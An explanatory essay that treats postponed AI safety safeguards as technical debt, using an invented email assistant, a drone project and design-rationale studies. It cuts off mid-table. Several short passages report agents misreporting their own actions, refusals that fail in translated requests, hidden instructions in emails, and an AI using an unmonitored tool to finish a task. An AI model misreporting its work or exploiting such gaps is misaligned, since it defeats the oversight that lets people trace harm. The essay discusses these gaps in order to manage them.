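# Documenting deferred safety decisions as technical debt in AI systems

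## Leaving a safeguard for later and writing it down

Teams often release AI systems with some of the safety work unfinished. A *safeguard* is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system, such as a refusal policy, a log, a monitor or an access limit. A *deferred safeguard* is one that a team knows it needs but chooses to postpone until after release. A *deferral record* is any written statement of the postponement, from a short code comment to a line in a published roadmap.

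*Technical debt* is the extra work that software engineers create for later when they take a shortcut to deliver software sooner. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, 2026) extends the idea to safety and security work on AI, with 34 guidelines and a framework for making such debts visible. It is far from obvious, though, that writing a safeguard down gets it built.

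### An invented example

A fictional company sells office software and has built an assistant that can read a user's email and files and send replies. On 1 March it opens the assistant to 200 people at six customer firms, all of which work in English. Two pieces of safety work remain. The team has tested its refusal policy (the rules about which requests the assistant must decline) only in English, and it has postponed logging tool calls, which are instructions the model sends to other software, such as "search the inbox for this name" or "send this text to this address".

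Tests in other languages would have shown the team whether the assistant declines in Hindi what it declines in English, which models often fail to do. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests in English and then in machine translation into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests but gave 35 to the 375 translated ones, about 9%. Of those 35, 24 were answers to requests that included a passage of background text, which is roughly how requests reach an assistant that reads email. The percentage is rough because another model labelled the answers and no native speaker checked them.

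Still, the team has decent reasons to wait. Its first customers work in English. The gap also seems to be closing without the team's help. Gaikwad contrasts the 9% with a 79% success rate that other researchers got against GPT-4 in 2023, though the two figures come from different models. The remedy is also expensive and not fully understood. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, call it costly and often impractical to align a model separately in each language. They took two models that had lost their refusals and retrained them to refuse. After training on English alone, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 9.1% of harmful requests in six less-resourced European languages, compared with 0.8% after training on all twelve languages in the study. The smaller model did better with English-only training, giving harmful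 answers to 3.3% of those requests, compared with 6.0% after training on all twelve.

Testing in English also gives less assurance of safety than the team might expect. Government institutes and offices from several countries tested two AI agents in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents were only marginally safer in English, behaving safely in about 40% of tasks, and that one of the two agents accounted for the difference.

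Waiting for complaints would be a poor plan, however. Gaikwad points out that developers patch the failures they hear about, and that the public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. If the assistant misbehaves in Yoruba, the company may be slow to find out.

Adding the missing log wouldn't stop the assistant from sending a confidential note to the wrong person, but it would let someone find out what was sent and to whom. The assistant's final answer is a bad substitute because it may omit or misreport what the assistant did. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three agents on 12 routine tasks, run for the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. In one task, the agent arranges a meeting with an outside firm and emails a recap to everyone invited, working from notes that include a reminder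 to decide whether to sue that firm. The researchers had a judge model check for the reminder in the text the agent passed to the email tool, because the agent's closing message might not show the leak. They also found cases in which an agent's account of its actions didn't match the actions. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent and the test environment.

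Privacy is the reason for postponing the log in the example. A full log would hold the text of customers' emails, and the company's lawyers haven't decided who may read it or how long to keep it. The tools are also still changing every week. *Technical Debt*, a textbook chapter on building machine-learning products, offers some support for waiting. It says that a team that skips risk analysis may end up with a design it can't easily repair, whereas a team can usually add monitoring later without redesigning the system. That is true of the logging software, but a log built in June won't recover what the assistant sent in March.

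### Four records of one deferral

The team could write down the postponed logging in several ways. The cheapest is a comment at the relevant place in the code:

> TODO: log tool calls

When developers leave a safeguard for later and write that down, researchers call it *self-admitted technical debt*, a term for any technical debt that developers acknowledge in writing, usually in a comment such as TODO or in an issue. Only programmers who open the code file will see a comment, and they won't learn from it who should do the work or what might go wrong in the meantime.

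An issue is an entry in the tracker where the team keeps its list of work:

> Log every tool call (tool, input, result, time). Owner: Tomas. Effort: 3 days. Due: 1 June. If we don't do this, we can't trace a leaked email.

The issue has a person and a date attached, and it is listed with the other work competing for Tomas's time. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, 2026), which grew out of work with three company teams, recommends recording much the same information: the risks of leaving the debt in place, the effort of fixing it, and a date for the team to review the issue again.

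A decision record sets out why the team chose as it did:

> We are releasing without tool-call logs because we have no rule yet for storing customers' email text. We considered logging only tool names (too little to trace a leak) and delaying the release by six weeks (the pilot customers would leave). We assume only the 200 pilot users have access. We will reconsider this decision before giving anyone else access.

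This is *design rationale*, the reasons for a design decision, including the alternatives rejected and the assumptions made. A reader can use it a year later to check whether the assumption about 200 users still holds, which they couldn't do with the comment or the issue. The last sentence of the rationale is a *closing condition*, the date or event that obliges a team to complete a deferred safeguard or reconsider the deferral. The 1 June date in the issue is also a closing condition.

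The deferral can also appear as an open item in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use:

> The claim that staff can detect and trace an email sent to the wrong recipient is still open. There is no evidence for it because logging has not been built. Until the claim is closed, the argument covers only the pilot.

The missing log leaves a gap in the safety case, which somebody has to sign. Teams that write safety cases usually also keep a *hazard log*, a list of the system's known hazards and the status of the work on each. "Assistant emails confidential text to an outsider" would be one entry. If the company also has a *release gate*, a rule that blocks a release until stated conditions are met, it can require the team to close the open item before the assistant is sold more widely. Without a gate, a busy manager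 may not even read the item.

### Debt, principal and interest

The debt metaphor comes from Cunningham (1992). *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* describes how a small team at Wyatt Software developed a working prototype into a product for managers of short-term securities, releasing early and rewriting sections as they matured. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. A little debt speeds development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute that programmers spend on code that isn't quite right counts as interest, and enough interest can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Cunningham saw the alternative, working out the entire program on paper before writing any of it, as paying everything up front.

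Cunningham wrote of debt, repayment and interest but never used the phrase "technical debt" or the word "principal". Later writers introduced both. *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies* (2016) uses Curtis, Sappidi and Szynkarski's definitions, in which the principal is the cost of repairing the fault and the interest is the continuing cost of leaving it unrepaired. For a postponed safeguard, the *principal* is the cost of fixing the shortcut on the day the team takes it, and the *interest* is the growth of that cost until the team fixes it.

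Suppose the assistant has four tools on 1 March, and adding logs to them would take three days, which is the principal. By September it has fourteen tools, built without logging in mind, and adding logs takes eight days, of which five are interest.

On those figures, the team should build the log now unless it doubts that the assistant will last until September. If the company drops the product in May, nobody ever does the work. If the team gives the assistant a one-in-three chance of surviving, waiting means an average of about 2.7 days of work (a third of eight), slightly less than the three days it would take to build the log now. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) develops this reasoning formally. It treats a deliberate shortcut as an option in the financial sense, a choice that the holder may or may not use, and works out when a team should repay the debt and when it should abandon it.

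None of this arithmetic includes the harm. *Exposure* is the probability of harm while the safeguard is missing, multiplied by the size of the harm. If there is a 1% chance before September of a €400,000 leak that the company would have caught in time with a log, the exposure is €4,000. Customers bear part of that loss, and an estimate of programmers' days leaves it out, which is one reason to treat safety debt separately from ordinary technical debt.

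In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues applied the metaphor of technical debt to machine learning. They argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus others, such as dependence on changing data. They accepted that teams often have sound reasons to take on debt, but considered hidden debt dangerous because it grows unnoticed.

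A deferral record makes the debt visible and shows that the team took it on deliberately, though a deliberate choice can still be a bad one. The *Technical Debt* chapter, following the programmer Martin Fowler, separates deliberate from inadvertent debt and prudent from reckless debt. One of its examples of reckless debt is a company that skips safety tests of a delivery robot's perception models to speed up development, which would be reckless even if the company recorded the decision.

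### Five ways a deferral can end

By September the postponed log will have met one of five fates. The table assumes that the team wrote only the code comment.

| Fate | What happened in the example | Is the comment still there? | Does the assistant log its tool calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | Tomas built the log | Usually not | Yes |
| Deleted without being done | A colleague rewrote the email code and threw out the old file, comment included | No | No |
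| Made irrelevant by a change | The company withdrew the assistant's access to email and files | Usually not | No, and it no longer needs to |
| Formally accepted for good | A director signed a decision to run without logs, for privacy's sake | Perhaps not | No |
| Forgotten | Tomas changed teams and nobody took over the work | Yes | No |

Deferring a safeguard is not a failure if the safeguard is no longer relevant. Wiese makes the same point about ordinary technical debt, which stops mattering when the owners will replace the system without modifying it again. Formal acceptance is harder to judge. The risk remains, but a named person has decided to accept it and can answer for that decision. If the deferral is forgotten, the company carries the same risk without anyone having decided to accept it.

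Suppose an auditor searches the code in September and finds no comment. Four of the five rows fit that observation, but the assistant has a log in only one of them. The auditor could also make the opposite mistake, because Tomas may build the log and leave the comment in place. *Removal* of the record is therefore different from *completion* of the deferred work. Counting vanished comments measures removal, but finding out whether the work was completed requires checking what changed in the software.

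In *Wait For It*, Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) checked by hand a sample of deleted comments from five open-source projects to see whether the problems that programmers had admitted in them were fixed. In 58% of the cases, the programmer had removed the comment without fixing the problem, often by deleting the code around it. Two readers looking at the same change didn't always agree at first on whether it was a fix.

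The other three records can preserve more. A tracker can keep a closed issue and the reason for closing it, if whoever closes it gives one. A decision record normally stays on file after the team reverses the decision, and a reviewer can ask what evidence closed an item in a safety case. These records help an outsider reconstruct what happened, but that doesn't mean that writing them led anyone to act.

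Suppose Tomas builds the log in the last week of May, just before his deadline. You couldn't tell from the record whether the issue in the tracker prompted him or whether he would have built it anyway, perhaps because a customer's security officer had demanded logs that month. Comparing teams that keep records with teams that don't won't settle whether writing deferrals down helps, because a careful team is likely both to record its deferrals and to finish the deferred work. Writing them down may even do some harm, if people feel that a risk is under control once it has an entry in the tracker.

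Hardly anyone has directly tested whether writing down a deferred AI safeguard changes what happens to it. The nearest evidence is older and comes from research on self-admitted technical debt, on attempts to capture design rationale, and on the upkeep of safety cases.

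## How safety debt differs from ordinary technical debt

The assistant's missing log hardly counts as technical debt under the field's standard definition. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) reports on a seminar where researchers, practitioners and tool vendors agreed that technical debt has an impact "limited to internal system qualities", chiefly how easily a team can maintain and extend the software. That definition excludes the harm a leaked email does to the people it concerns, which doesn't depend on how tidy the code is.

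The difference is clearest when work on the software stops. Technical debt stops accumulating interest once nobody touches the code, as Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reframing Technical Debt*. Suppose the company stops developing the assistant in September, with fourteen tools and no log. The log won't get any harder to build, but customers will keep sending email through the assistant, and an untraceable leak will be as likely in October as it was in August.

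Two pairs of authors, one building drone software and the other writing about AI, have used the term *safety debt* for what the standard definition of technical debt leaves out.

### Safety debt in a drone project

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018), in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, define safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that let a team release working software before it meets its safety requirements. The idea came from their work at the University of Notre Dame on Dronology, a system for controlling several small drones in emergencies. Their team of five to twelve people worked in *sprints*, short periods that each end with working software. They spent about 80 person-hours listing hazards early on, but they kept finding new ones in field tests and in meetings with the drones' intended users.

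In early sprints, the team made it possible to fly several drones at once. The matching safety requirement, that drones always stay at least three metres apart, was much harder to meet. The team went through several rounds of prototypes and redesign to develop collision avoidance it could trust, and was still working on it when the paper appeared. To continue field tests in the meantime, the team added a temporary requirement that flight routes shall not overlap.

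The project also had a *Safety Master*, a role that Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser added to the usual ones. The Safety Master was responsible for all the safety work, had the final say on whether a version was safe to release, and led the whole team through a safety check at the end of each sprint. If the team had built a feature without all of its safety requirements, or hadn't yet tested them properly, the release did not count as safe. The team could still fly that release in tests under a restriction such as the rule about routes.

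The team also looked for new hazards at the start of each sprint, which led to another deferral. The project's outside partners wanted to launch drones from a boat. A drone told to return to its launch point would fly to where the boat had been and probably land in the water. Even if the boat hadn't moved, a GPS error could bring the drone down on somebody aboard. The team allowed launches from the boat, sent returning drones to a safe spot on the river bank, and deferred boat landings.

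Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser then used the full process for three sprints before a public river-rescue demonstration in April 2018. Six people listed 66 potential hazards in about two and a half hours. They left many to checklists, preflight inspections and outside bodies such as the police, and chose 12 to deal with during the sprints. They wrote seven new safety requirements, including one for the planning software to warn the user when routes overlap. During the first sprint they visited the river and found the take-off area so narrow that a small GPS error could topple a landing drone into the water. They changed the landing procedure and moved that work to the front of the second sprint.

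This is an experience report on a single project, written by the people who devised the method. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the Safety Master and the checks contributed. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser acknowledge that they haven't tested the process on anyone else's project. They also hadn't resolved their main debt, trusted collision avoidance, when they published. The paper is better evidence for the more modest claim that a team can record a safety gap together with a restriction on use, and that the restriction can start to protect people before anyone closes the gap.

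### A definition for AI

*We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. The paper bases this idea on safety claims. In one example, a company can't support the claim that "staff can trace any email that the assistant sends to the wrong person" until somebody builds a log. Wallich and Douglas propose that teams record such gaps in a register, and they count exposure alongside principal and interest.

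Unlike Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's definition, Wallich and Douglas's does not require anyone to have put off safety work. Wallich and Douglas argue that developers often rely on safety measures that won't scale to more capable and less transparent models. A developer could therefore build every safeguard on its list and still incur safety debt when the next model arrives. Theirs is a position paper, so it supports this claim with argument rather than a count of cases.

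### Four differences

Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why AI safety debt is harder to manage than technical debt. One is that the capabilities of AI systems, and the settings in which people use them, change unpredictably. Suppose one of the assistant's customer firms opens an office in Lagos, and the staff there write to the assistant in Yoruba. The untested part of the refusal policy now matters, even though the code has not changed. A new version of the underlying model could have the same effect by making the assistant more useful in languages where nobody has tested its refusals. Tukur adds that model updates, drifting data and growing autonomy let failures spread between parts of a system.

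Ordinary technical debt depends on change too. Wiese thinks it has become a problem in recent years because teams now change their software continually, in some cases by the minute. But a team makes those changes itself and its own work slows as a result, whereas it may never hear about the office in Lagos. The log is a weaker example of this difference, because the work it requires grows mainly as the team adds tools, which the team can foresee.

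Closing a gap may also require solving an open scientific problem. The log doesn't, since Tomas can build it in three days. Testing the refusal policy in Hindi is also easy, but fixing any problems the tests find may not be. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that training in more languages can make a model's refusals worse as well as better, so the company can't say in advance whether the fix will take a week or a quarter. This problem isn't confined to AI. The drone team also had trouble estimating how long collision avoidance would take, but it could at least define success exactly, as three metres between drones at all times.

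The harm also falls largely on third parties. The six customer firms signed contracts and could have asked for a discount or walked away, but a job applicant whose medical note is attached to one of their emails had no such choice. This seems to be the sharpest difference from ordinary technical debt, because it removes the pressure to repay. Wiese observes that developers notice the direct consequences of technical debt, such as missed deadlines and work that takes longer than estimated. If nothing leaks, they notice little from a year without a log. Bystanders under a drone are placed much like the job applicant, so harm to third parties is a feature of safety debt in general.

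Finally, adversaries and AI systems may exploit safety gaps, whereas untidy code doesn't get worse because somebody is looking for it. A missing log becomes more dangerous once a dishonest employee at a customer firm discovers that the assistant will forward files without leaving a trace. Similarly, a user who learns that the assistant declines a request in English but not in Swahili will ask in Swahili. The chance of harm can stay close to zero for months and then jump, so months without an incident are weak evidence that the system will stay safe.

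Software had adversaries long before AI assistants, and researchers had already extended the debt metaphor to cover them. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021) cites earlier work that used it to identify vulnerabilities, rank security weaknesses and estimate the loss to a business if someone exploits them. The newer worry is that the AI system itself might use a gap left by a deferred safety decision, for instance by sending a file through the one tool that nobody monitors because that is the quickest way to finish a task. This risk looks small for an office assistant with four tools, but it is larger for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

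### An invented sum

Suppose that testing and fixing the refusal policy in other languages would take ten engineer-days in March, and that each month the team adds features that need two more days of the same work. Suppose also that there is a 0.5% chance each month that the assistant, in an untested language, will help someone do serious harm, and that the harm to everyone affected is equivalent to 2,000 engineer-days.

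| Months of waiting | Cost of the repair (engineer-days) | Expected harm so far (engineer-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 60 |
| 12 | 34 | 120 |

After a year the repair takes 10 + (12 × 2) = 34 days, of which 24 are interest. The expected harm is 12 × 0.5% × 2,000 = 120 days, or about 117 if the harm can happen only once. The team's own ledger shows only the 34. The 2016 seminar report by Avgeriou and colleagues would call all 34 days the "current principal" and keep the word "interest" for effects such as slower work and extra bugs in the meantime, but those categories also leave out the 120 days of expected harm.

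Leaving some of the losses from delayed safety work out of the ledger can change what the team decides. Suppose another month of delay adds two days to the ledger, but the full loss is twelve days. The same engineers could use that month to finish a new feature, and having it a month sooner is worth five days to the company. Going by the ledger, the team would choose the feature, even though the delay loses seven days more than the feature gains.

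Customers' exposure to risk also weakens the argument for waiting to see whether a product survives. With the log, waiting saved about a third of a day on average. Dropping the assistant would make the repair unnecessary, but customers would already have been at risk for months. Such a small saving hardly justifies that risk.

Experience may not correct the mistake, because with a 0.5% monthly chance of an incident, about 94% of teams that wait a year will have none. They will see 34 days of work and reasonably conclude that waiting did little harm.

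The 0.5% is the weak point of this calculation because nobody can measure it for a new product. If the true figure is 0.1%, expected harm is two days a month, the same as the interest, and at 0.01% it hardly matters. A team would do better to write down a range. Between 0.05% and 1% a month, expected harm over the year runs from 12 days to 240, or from half the interest to ten times as much. That range is too wide to plan a budget on, but it does show that expected harm may exceed the 34 days.

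### Hard cases

During one Dronology test, a new operator took manual control with the throttle all the way down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The handover had worked on many earlier flights, and the team had not identified the hazard. The project had no safety debt before the crash under Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's definition, because nobody had decided to put anything off. Wallich and Douglas's definition does count the handover as debt, because the system needed a safer one. Technical-debt researchers have tended to take the broader view, and the 2016 seminar report notes that teams often take on debt unintentionally. But the narrower definition is more useful for studying whether records help, because a team can't record a flaw it doesn't know about.

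The team could record the flaw only after the crash. It then wrote a requirement that a drone hover in place at handover, found no perfect way to meet it, and entered operator training in the safety case as a stopgap. From then on, the hover requirement was a safety debt under either definition.

"Debt" also seems the wrong word for a risk that the company accepts permanently. If a director decides that the assistant will never have logs, nobody intends to repay anything. The engineers can take the item off their list, but the exposure doesn't change. A lender can forgive a loan, but here the company is the borrower and has forgiven its own debt without consulting the people who might bear the loss. The decision may still be right, but it belongs on a list of accepted risks, with the director's name and reasons, so that somebody can reopen it when the customers or the tools change.

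The debt metaphor misleads when no one knows how to build a safeguard, because it implies that the company could settle the debt if it chose to. Suppose the team wants a guarantee that the assistant will never obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an incoming email, and no known method provides one. The team then can't put a figure on the principal, and an entry such as "Due: 1 June" would be made up. The team can still reduce the exposure, as the drone team did when it banned overlapping routes, for example by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything after reading a stranger's email. It could also decide not to release the feature.

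People also disagree about whether a safeguard is necessary. Suppose an engineer wants refusal tests in Swahili and the product manager replies that no customer writes Swahili. Wallich and Douglas's definition depends on the safety approach the system needs, which is what these two disagree about. Avgeriou and colleagues take both sides of the same question about technical debt in their 2025 manifesto. They write that teams should deal with what developers see as debt even when no metric supports them, but also that not every issue people raise is debt. In Dronology, the Safety Master would have decided whether the tests were necessary.

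A decision of that kind settles what the team does next, though it doesn't show who was right. It would help to record the losing view and an event that would reopen the question, such as signing the first customer in Nairobi. Without that note, the company will later have no evidence that anyone foresaw the problem.

### Is "debt" the right word?

Safety debt puts other people at risk, so critics can fairly object that the word "debt" makes it sound like a private loan, where the borrower agrees to the terms and repays the money. In the World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* (2023), Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics, says that the people who incur "ethical debt" are rarely the ones who suffer the consequences. Fiesler also recalls a *New York Times* report of an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it a fatal error to worry,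 at that moment, about "things that can be fixed later". The language of debt can make that attitude sound like ordinary business prudence. A prompt rewrite could clear the small debts Cunningham described, but it can't retrieve a confidential note sent to the wrong person. Safety debt is more like driving without insurance, where the driver saves the premium every month and usually gets away with it, but somebody else may have to pay for a crash.

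If anything, the objection applies more strongly to deferred safeguards than to ethical debt. Fiesler attributes ethical debt to not considering possible harms. *Foresight for ethical AI* similarly describes developers who assume their tool is ethical and don't address the consequences until harm appears. A team that defers a safeguard, by contrast, has considered the harm and proceeded anyway.

Another danger is that the word "debt" will come to mean too little. Tukur's review counts 31 types of AI technical debt, including "cultural" and "ethical" debt. Avgeriou and colleagues warn in the 2025 manifesto that such broad use of the term has caused confusion and made real debts harder to manage.

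The word "debt" is useful because people outside engineering understand it. The 2016 seminar report calls the metaphor an effective way for developers to explain trade-offs to other decision makers, and a busy manager is more likely to read about a debt than about an unmet safety requirement. The definitions also don't treat the debt as a private matter. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser speak of obligations, and Wallich and Douglas include harm to third parties among their reasons for treating AI safety debt differently.

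That answer seems good enough if the deferral record has a separate line for exposure and names the people exposed. The issue in the assistant example mentions a leaked email, but its only fields are owner, effort and date. A manager who sorts the tracker by effort will see "3 days" and nothing about the job applicant.

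## Why deferrals and their reasons go unrecorded

Neither the code comment nor the issue in the tracker records why the team thought the work could wait. Suppose Priya, an engineer, joins the team in August and finds "TODO: log tool calls". The team may have put this off because it was busy that week, or for a good reason that still applies. Priya can only ask Tomas, who has moved to another team and vaguely remembers something about lawyers. If the team had written down its reasons, Priya could check whether each one still applies.

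| Reason for waiting in March | What would end it | Who would know first |
|---|---|---|
| Only 200 pilot users have access | The company sells the assistant more widely | Sales staff |
| There is no rule for storing customers' email text | The lawyers agree on one | The lawyers |
| The tools change every week | The set of tools settles down | The engineers |

Two of these three changes happen among people who never open the code. If someone shows them a written assumption, they have something to watch for.

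Recording only some of the reasons for a deferral can be worse than recording none. Horner and Atwood (2006) warn in *Design Rationale* that incomplete records do harm when later readers draw the wrong conclusions from them. If the team had recorded only the privacy problem, the company could sell the assistant to 5,000 people while everyone waited for the lawyers and believed the deferral was still sound.

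### One deferral in three notations

The oldest method of recording design rationale is the Issue-Based Information System, or IBIS, which Kunz and Rittel introduced in 1970. Branham, Harrison and McCrickard, in *Making Design Rationale Matter*, trace it to Rittel's view that planning problems have no right answers, only better and worse ones, and that the people affected by a plan disagree about which is which. Rittel wanted planners to have those arguments in the open. An IBIS record is a network of design questions ("issues"), the answers that people chose or rejected, and the arguments on each side, as Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) describe it in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*. The postponed log would look like this:

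A team deciding whether to release an assistant before it logs its tool calls might record three options. The team chose to release to the pilot firms now and add the log later, because the firms would leave if it waited six weeks and only 200 people have access, even though it couldn't trace a misdirected email. It rejected waiting six weeks to release with a full log, which would let it trace leaks from the first day but lose the pilot firms. It also rejected logging only the names of the tools, which would store no email text but record too little to trace a leak. The record would also include a new issue raised by the chosen option, which is who may read a log of customers' emails and how long the team should keep it.

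IBIS works well for the last line, where one answer raises another question. Anyone who follows the link can see that the log depends on the lawyers.

MacLean, Young and colleagues (1991), in *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, proposed a tidier notation, usually shortened to QOC, to make the trade-offs in a design easier to discuss. The designers write down a question, list the options, and mark how each option does on each criterion. For the question "How should the first release handle logging?", the result might be:

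| Option | Keeps the pilot firms | Lets staff trace a leak | Stores no email text | Needs no work before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a log (chosen) | + | − | + | + |
| Release with a log of tool names | + | − | + | − |
| Wait for a full log | − | + | − | − |

The first two rows differ only in the last column. That might make the team reconsider the cheap log, which would at least show that the assistant sent an email at 14:05. But the table doesn't show that the choice depends on having only 200 users.

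*Rationale Management in Software Engineering* (Dutoit, McCall and colleagues, 2006) describes IBIS as a way to capture an argument while people are having it, and QOC as a way to reconstruct the reasoning after the decision. A reconstruction is neater, but the people writing it already know which option was chosen.

Many software teams now use something plainer, the architecture decision record. It sets out a decision record like the one shown earlier under a few fixed headings, in a short text file that teams often keep beside the code:

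> 7. Release the pilot without tool-call logs
>
> Status: accepted, 1 March.
>
> Context: The pilot has 200 users at six firms. We don't yet have a rule for storing customers' email text. The tools change weekly.
>
> Decision: We will release now and build the log (3 days) once we have a storage rule.
>
> Consequences: Until the log is built, we can't trace a misdirected email. We will reopen this decision on 1 June, or before anyone outside the pilot gets access.

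If the team changes its mind, it normally writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded to preserve the history. This version leaves out most of the argument, including who disagreed, but keeps the assumption and the closing condition, which Priya needs most. A tired engineer could write it in 15 minutes.

### Who does the work and who gets the benefit

Even fifteen minutes spent recording a decision is a lot to ask of someone who gains nothing from it. In *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) call this the capture problem, "the spectre haunting all design rationale efforts". They build on Grudin's point that software for groups fails when one person does the work and another benefits. No designer, they argue, will write good rationale purely to help a stranger who may someday need it for an unknown task. MIT's Design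 Rationale Group (2010) adds that designing is more fun than documenting, and that designers gain little personally from writing down reasons they already know.

A record can be worth writing and still go unwritten, because the benefit may go to somebody other than the writer. Suppose a proper record takes Tomas half an hour, and there is a one-in-five chance that it will save a colleague two working days, or 16 hours. On average the company gains 3.2 hours for half an hour's work, but Tomas just falls half an hour behind on the next feature. With a deferred safeguard, the benefit can even go to somebody outside the company, like the job applicant, who will never know that the record existed.

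Buckingham Shum and colleagues conclude that a record has to be useful when it is written as well as later. A deferral record can be useful right away in small ways. Filling in the QOC table might lead the team to the cheap log. Once a manager accepts the decision record, Tomas isn't the only one answerable if something leaks.

### Five barriers

Horner and Atwood asked why far more papers describe systems for recording rationale than report success with them. They drew on design theory and earlier studies, not new data, so their list of barriers is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

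The first barrier is cognitive, because people can't consider every option. They settle for one that is good enough, and the record can only contain the options they thought of. Perhaps nobody on the assistant team considered logging each email's recipients but not its text. A reader in August won't find that option among the rejected ones and may wrongly assume somebody examined it and found a problem.

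People think of other reasons but never record them, which Horner and Atwood treat as a failure of capture. The team may settle a question in a corridor, or write the record a month later and misremember the reasons. An experienced engineer may sense that a tool is risky without being able to explain why. Someone who disagrees may stay silent to avoid an argument, so the minutes will show agreement.

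The notation used to record design reasons can make recording them harder. Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997), in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, taught QOC (Questions, Options, Criteria) to about twelve software designers at one company, then gave them fifteen minutes to outline a safety device for a gas jet that must not cause an explosion. The designers spent 31% of their conversation on the notation, arguing, for example, over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. They spent 29% on requirements such as safety and cost, and 24% on alternative designs. Eight months later, none of the seven designers who answered a follow-up had used QOC again, and none expected to.

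The study is small, and some of the designers' trouble surely came from having learned the method only twenty minutes earlier. Sutcliffe and Ryan add that no manager had pushed the designers to use it, and five of the seven said they had had no opportunity. Most of their work was adding features to existing software, which gave them few new designs to argue about. People postpone safeguards more often than they design a gas jet from scratch, so a short deferral record might catch on where QOC didn't. Still, the failure is evidence against any scheme that relies on a seminar and voluntary use.

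Buckingham Shum and colleagues say such notations tire people out because a beginner has to separate the ideas in a sentence, classify each one, give it a short name, and link it to the rest while trying to follow the discussion. But they think some of this effort is worthwhile because it is how people come to understand the problem. They propose having a trained person draw the map during the meeting, where everyone can see and correct it. That suits large decisions better than frequent, small deferrals.

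Retrieval is the next difficulty, because a record helps only if readers can find it and it answers their question. Free text is easy to write but hard to search, while structured records are the reverse. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, Karsenty (1996) gave designers the rationale documents for an earlier mechanical design that they were to reuse. The documents answered 41% of their questions. This is the figure usually cited, but later authors disagree about which questions those were.

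Horner and Atwood report that the documents answered 41% of the questions about design rationale, which were by far the most frequent kind. If so, the documents left most of the questions they were written to answer unanswered. Sutcliffe and Ryan report that the documents answered 41% of all the designers' questions, and that the rest included questions about how the device worked, which nobody would expect a list of reasons to answer. By that account, the documents did rather well. In either case, much of what the designers wanted to know was missing, even though somebody had written rationale for them.

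The barrier to usage is that a reader who finds the right record may still not know whether it applies, since a reason that was sound in one project may be wrong in another. The writer also gets no sign that the record helped anyone, and so has little to learn from. This barrier seems lower for deferred safeguards than for design rationale in general. Priya works on the same product as Tomas did and has one fairly narrow question, whether it is still acceptable to wait. A record of how many users Tomas assumed, and when, answers much of that question.

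Finally, some barriers are organisational. Horner and Atwood point out that the people who build a recording tool rarely control pay or promotion, so they can't make anyone use it. Horner and Atwood advise adding the record to software that people already have open, and making it useful to present users as well as future ones. For the assistant team, that would mean adding a field to the issue tracker rather than building a separate rationale system.

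The history of IBIS software supports them. Conklin and Burgess Yakemovic (1991) published the main industrial case study of the method in *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale*. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, who include Conklin himself, call the trial a limited success. It encouraged Conklin and others to launch QuestMap, a commercial product that let groups build IBIS maps on screen. A few organisations used it for long periods, but it didn't sell well enough to survive.

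Branham and colleagues are harsher about the whole field. They argue that researchers kept building new systems and testing them mostly in laboratories, and after forty years had still not established that recording rationale is useful in practice. Rationale may still help a great deal when people do record it, but the evidence for the barriers is stronger than the evidence for the benefits.

Language models might lower some of these barriers. In 2005 Buckingham Shum and colleagues wrote that automatically extracting useful content from meeting recordings was very challenging. A model can now draft a decision record from a transcript in seconds, which removes most of the typing. It can't recover an objection that nobody voiced or a reason that somebody deliberately kept quiet. If the transcript contains no reason, the model may make up a plausible one, and Priya would have no way to tell.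 Somebody who was at the meeting would have to check the draft, so the original team would still have some of the work.

### What architects leave out

Lack of time or budget is a more common reason for missing records than ignorance of the need for them. *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) analysed 81 complete responses from 547 invitations. The respondents were professional software designers with an average of 17 years in the industry. Asked why they didn't document rationale, 60.5% cited a lack of time or budget, 42% the lack of a standard, and about 30% the lack of a suitable tool. Only 9.9% thought such records were not useful, and 4.9% were unaware of the need for them.

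The more revealing answers concern what the architects did write down. The survey listed nine kinds of rationale and asked how important each was, how often people used it in their reasoning and how often they documented it. These are the shares of people who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale:

| Kind of rationale | Important | Often used | Often documented |
|---|---|---|---|
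| Constraints on the design | 87.6% | 87.6% | 82.7% |
| Assumptions | 74.0% | 64.1% | 79.0% |
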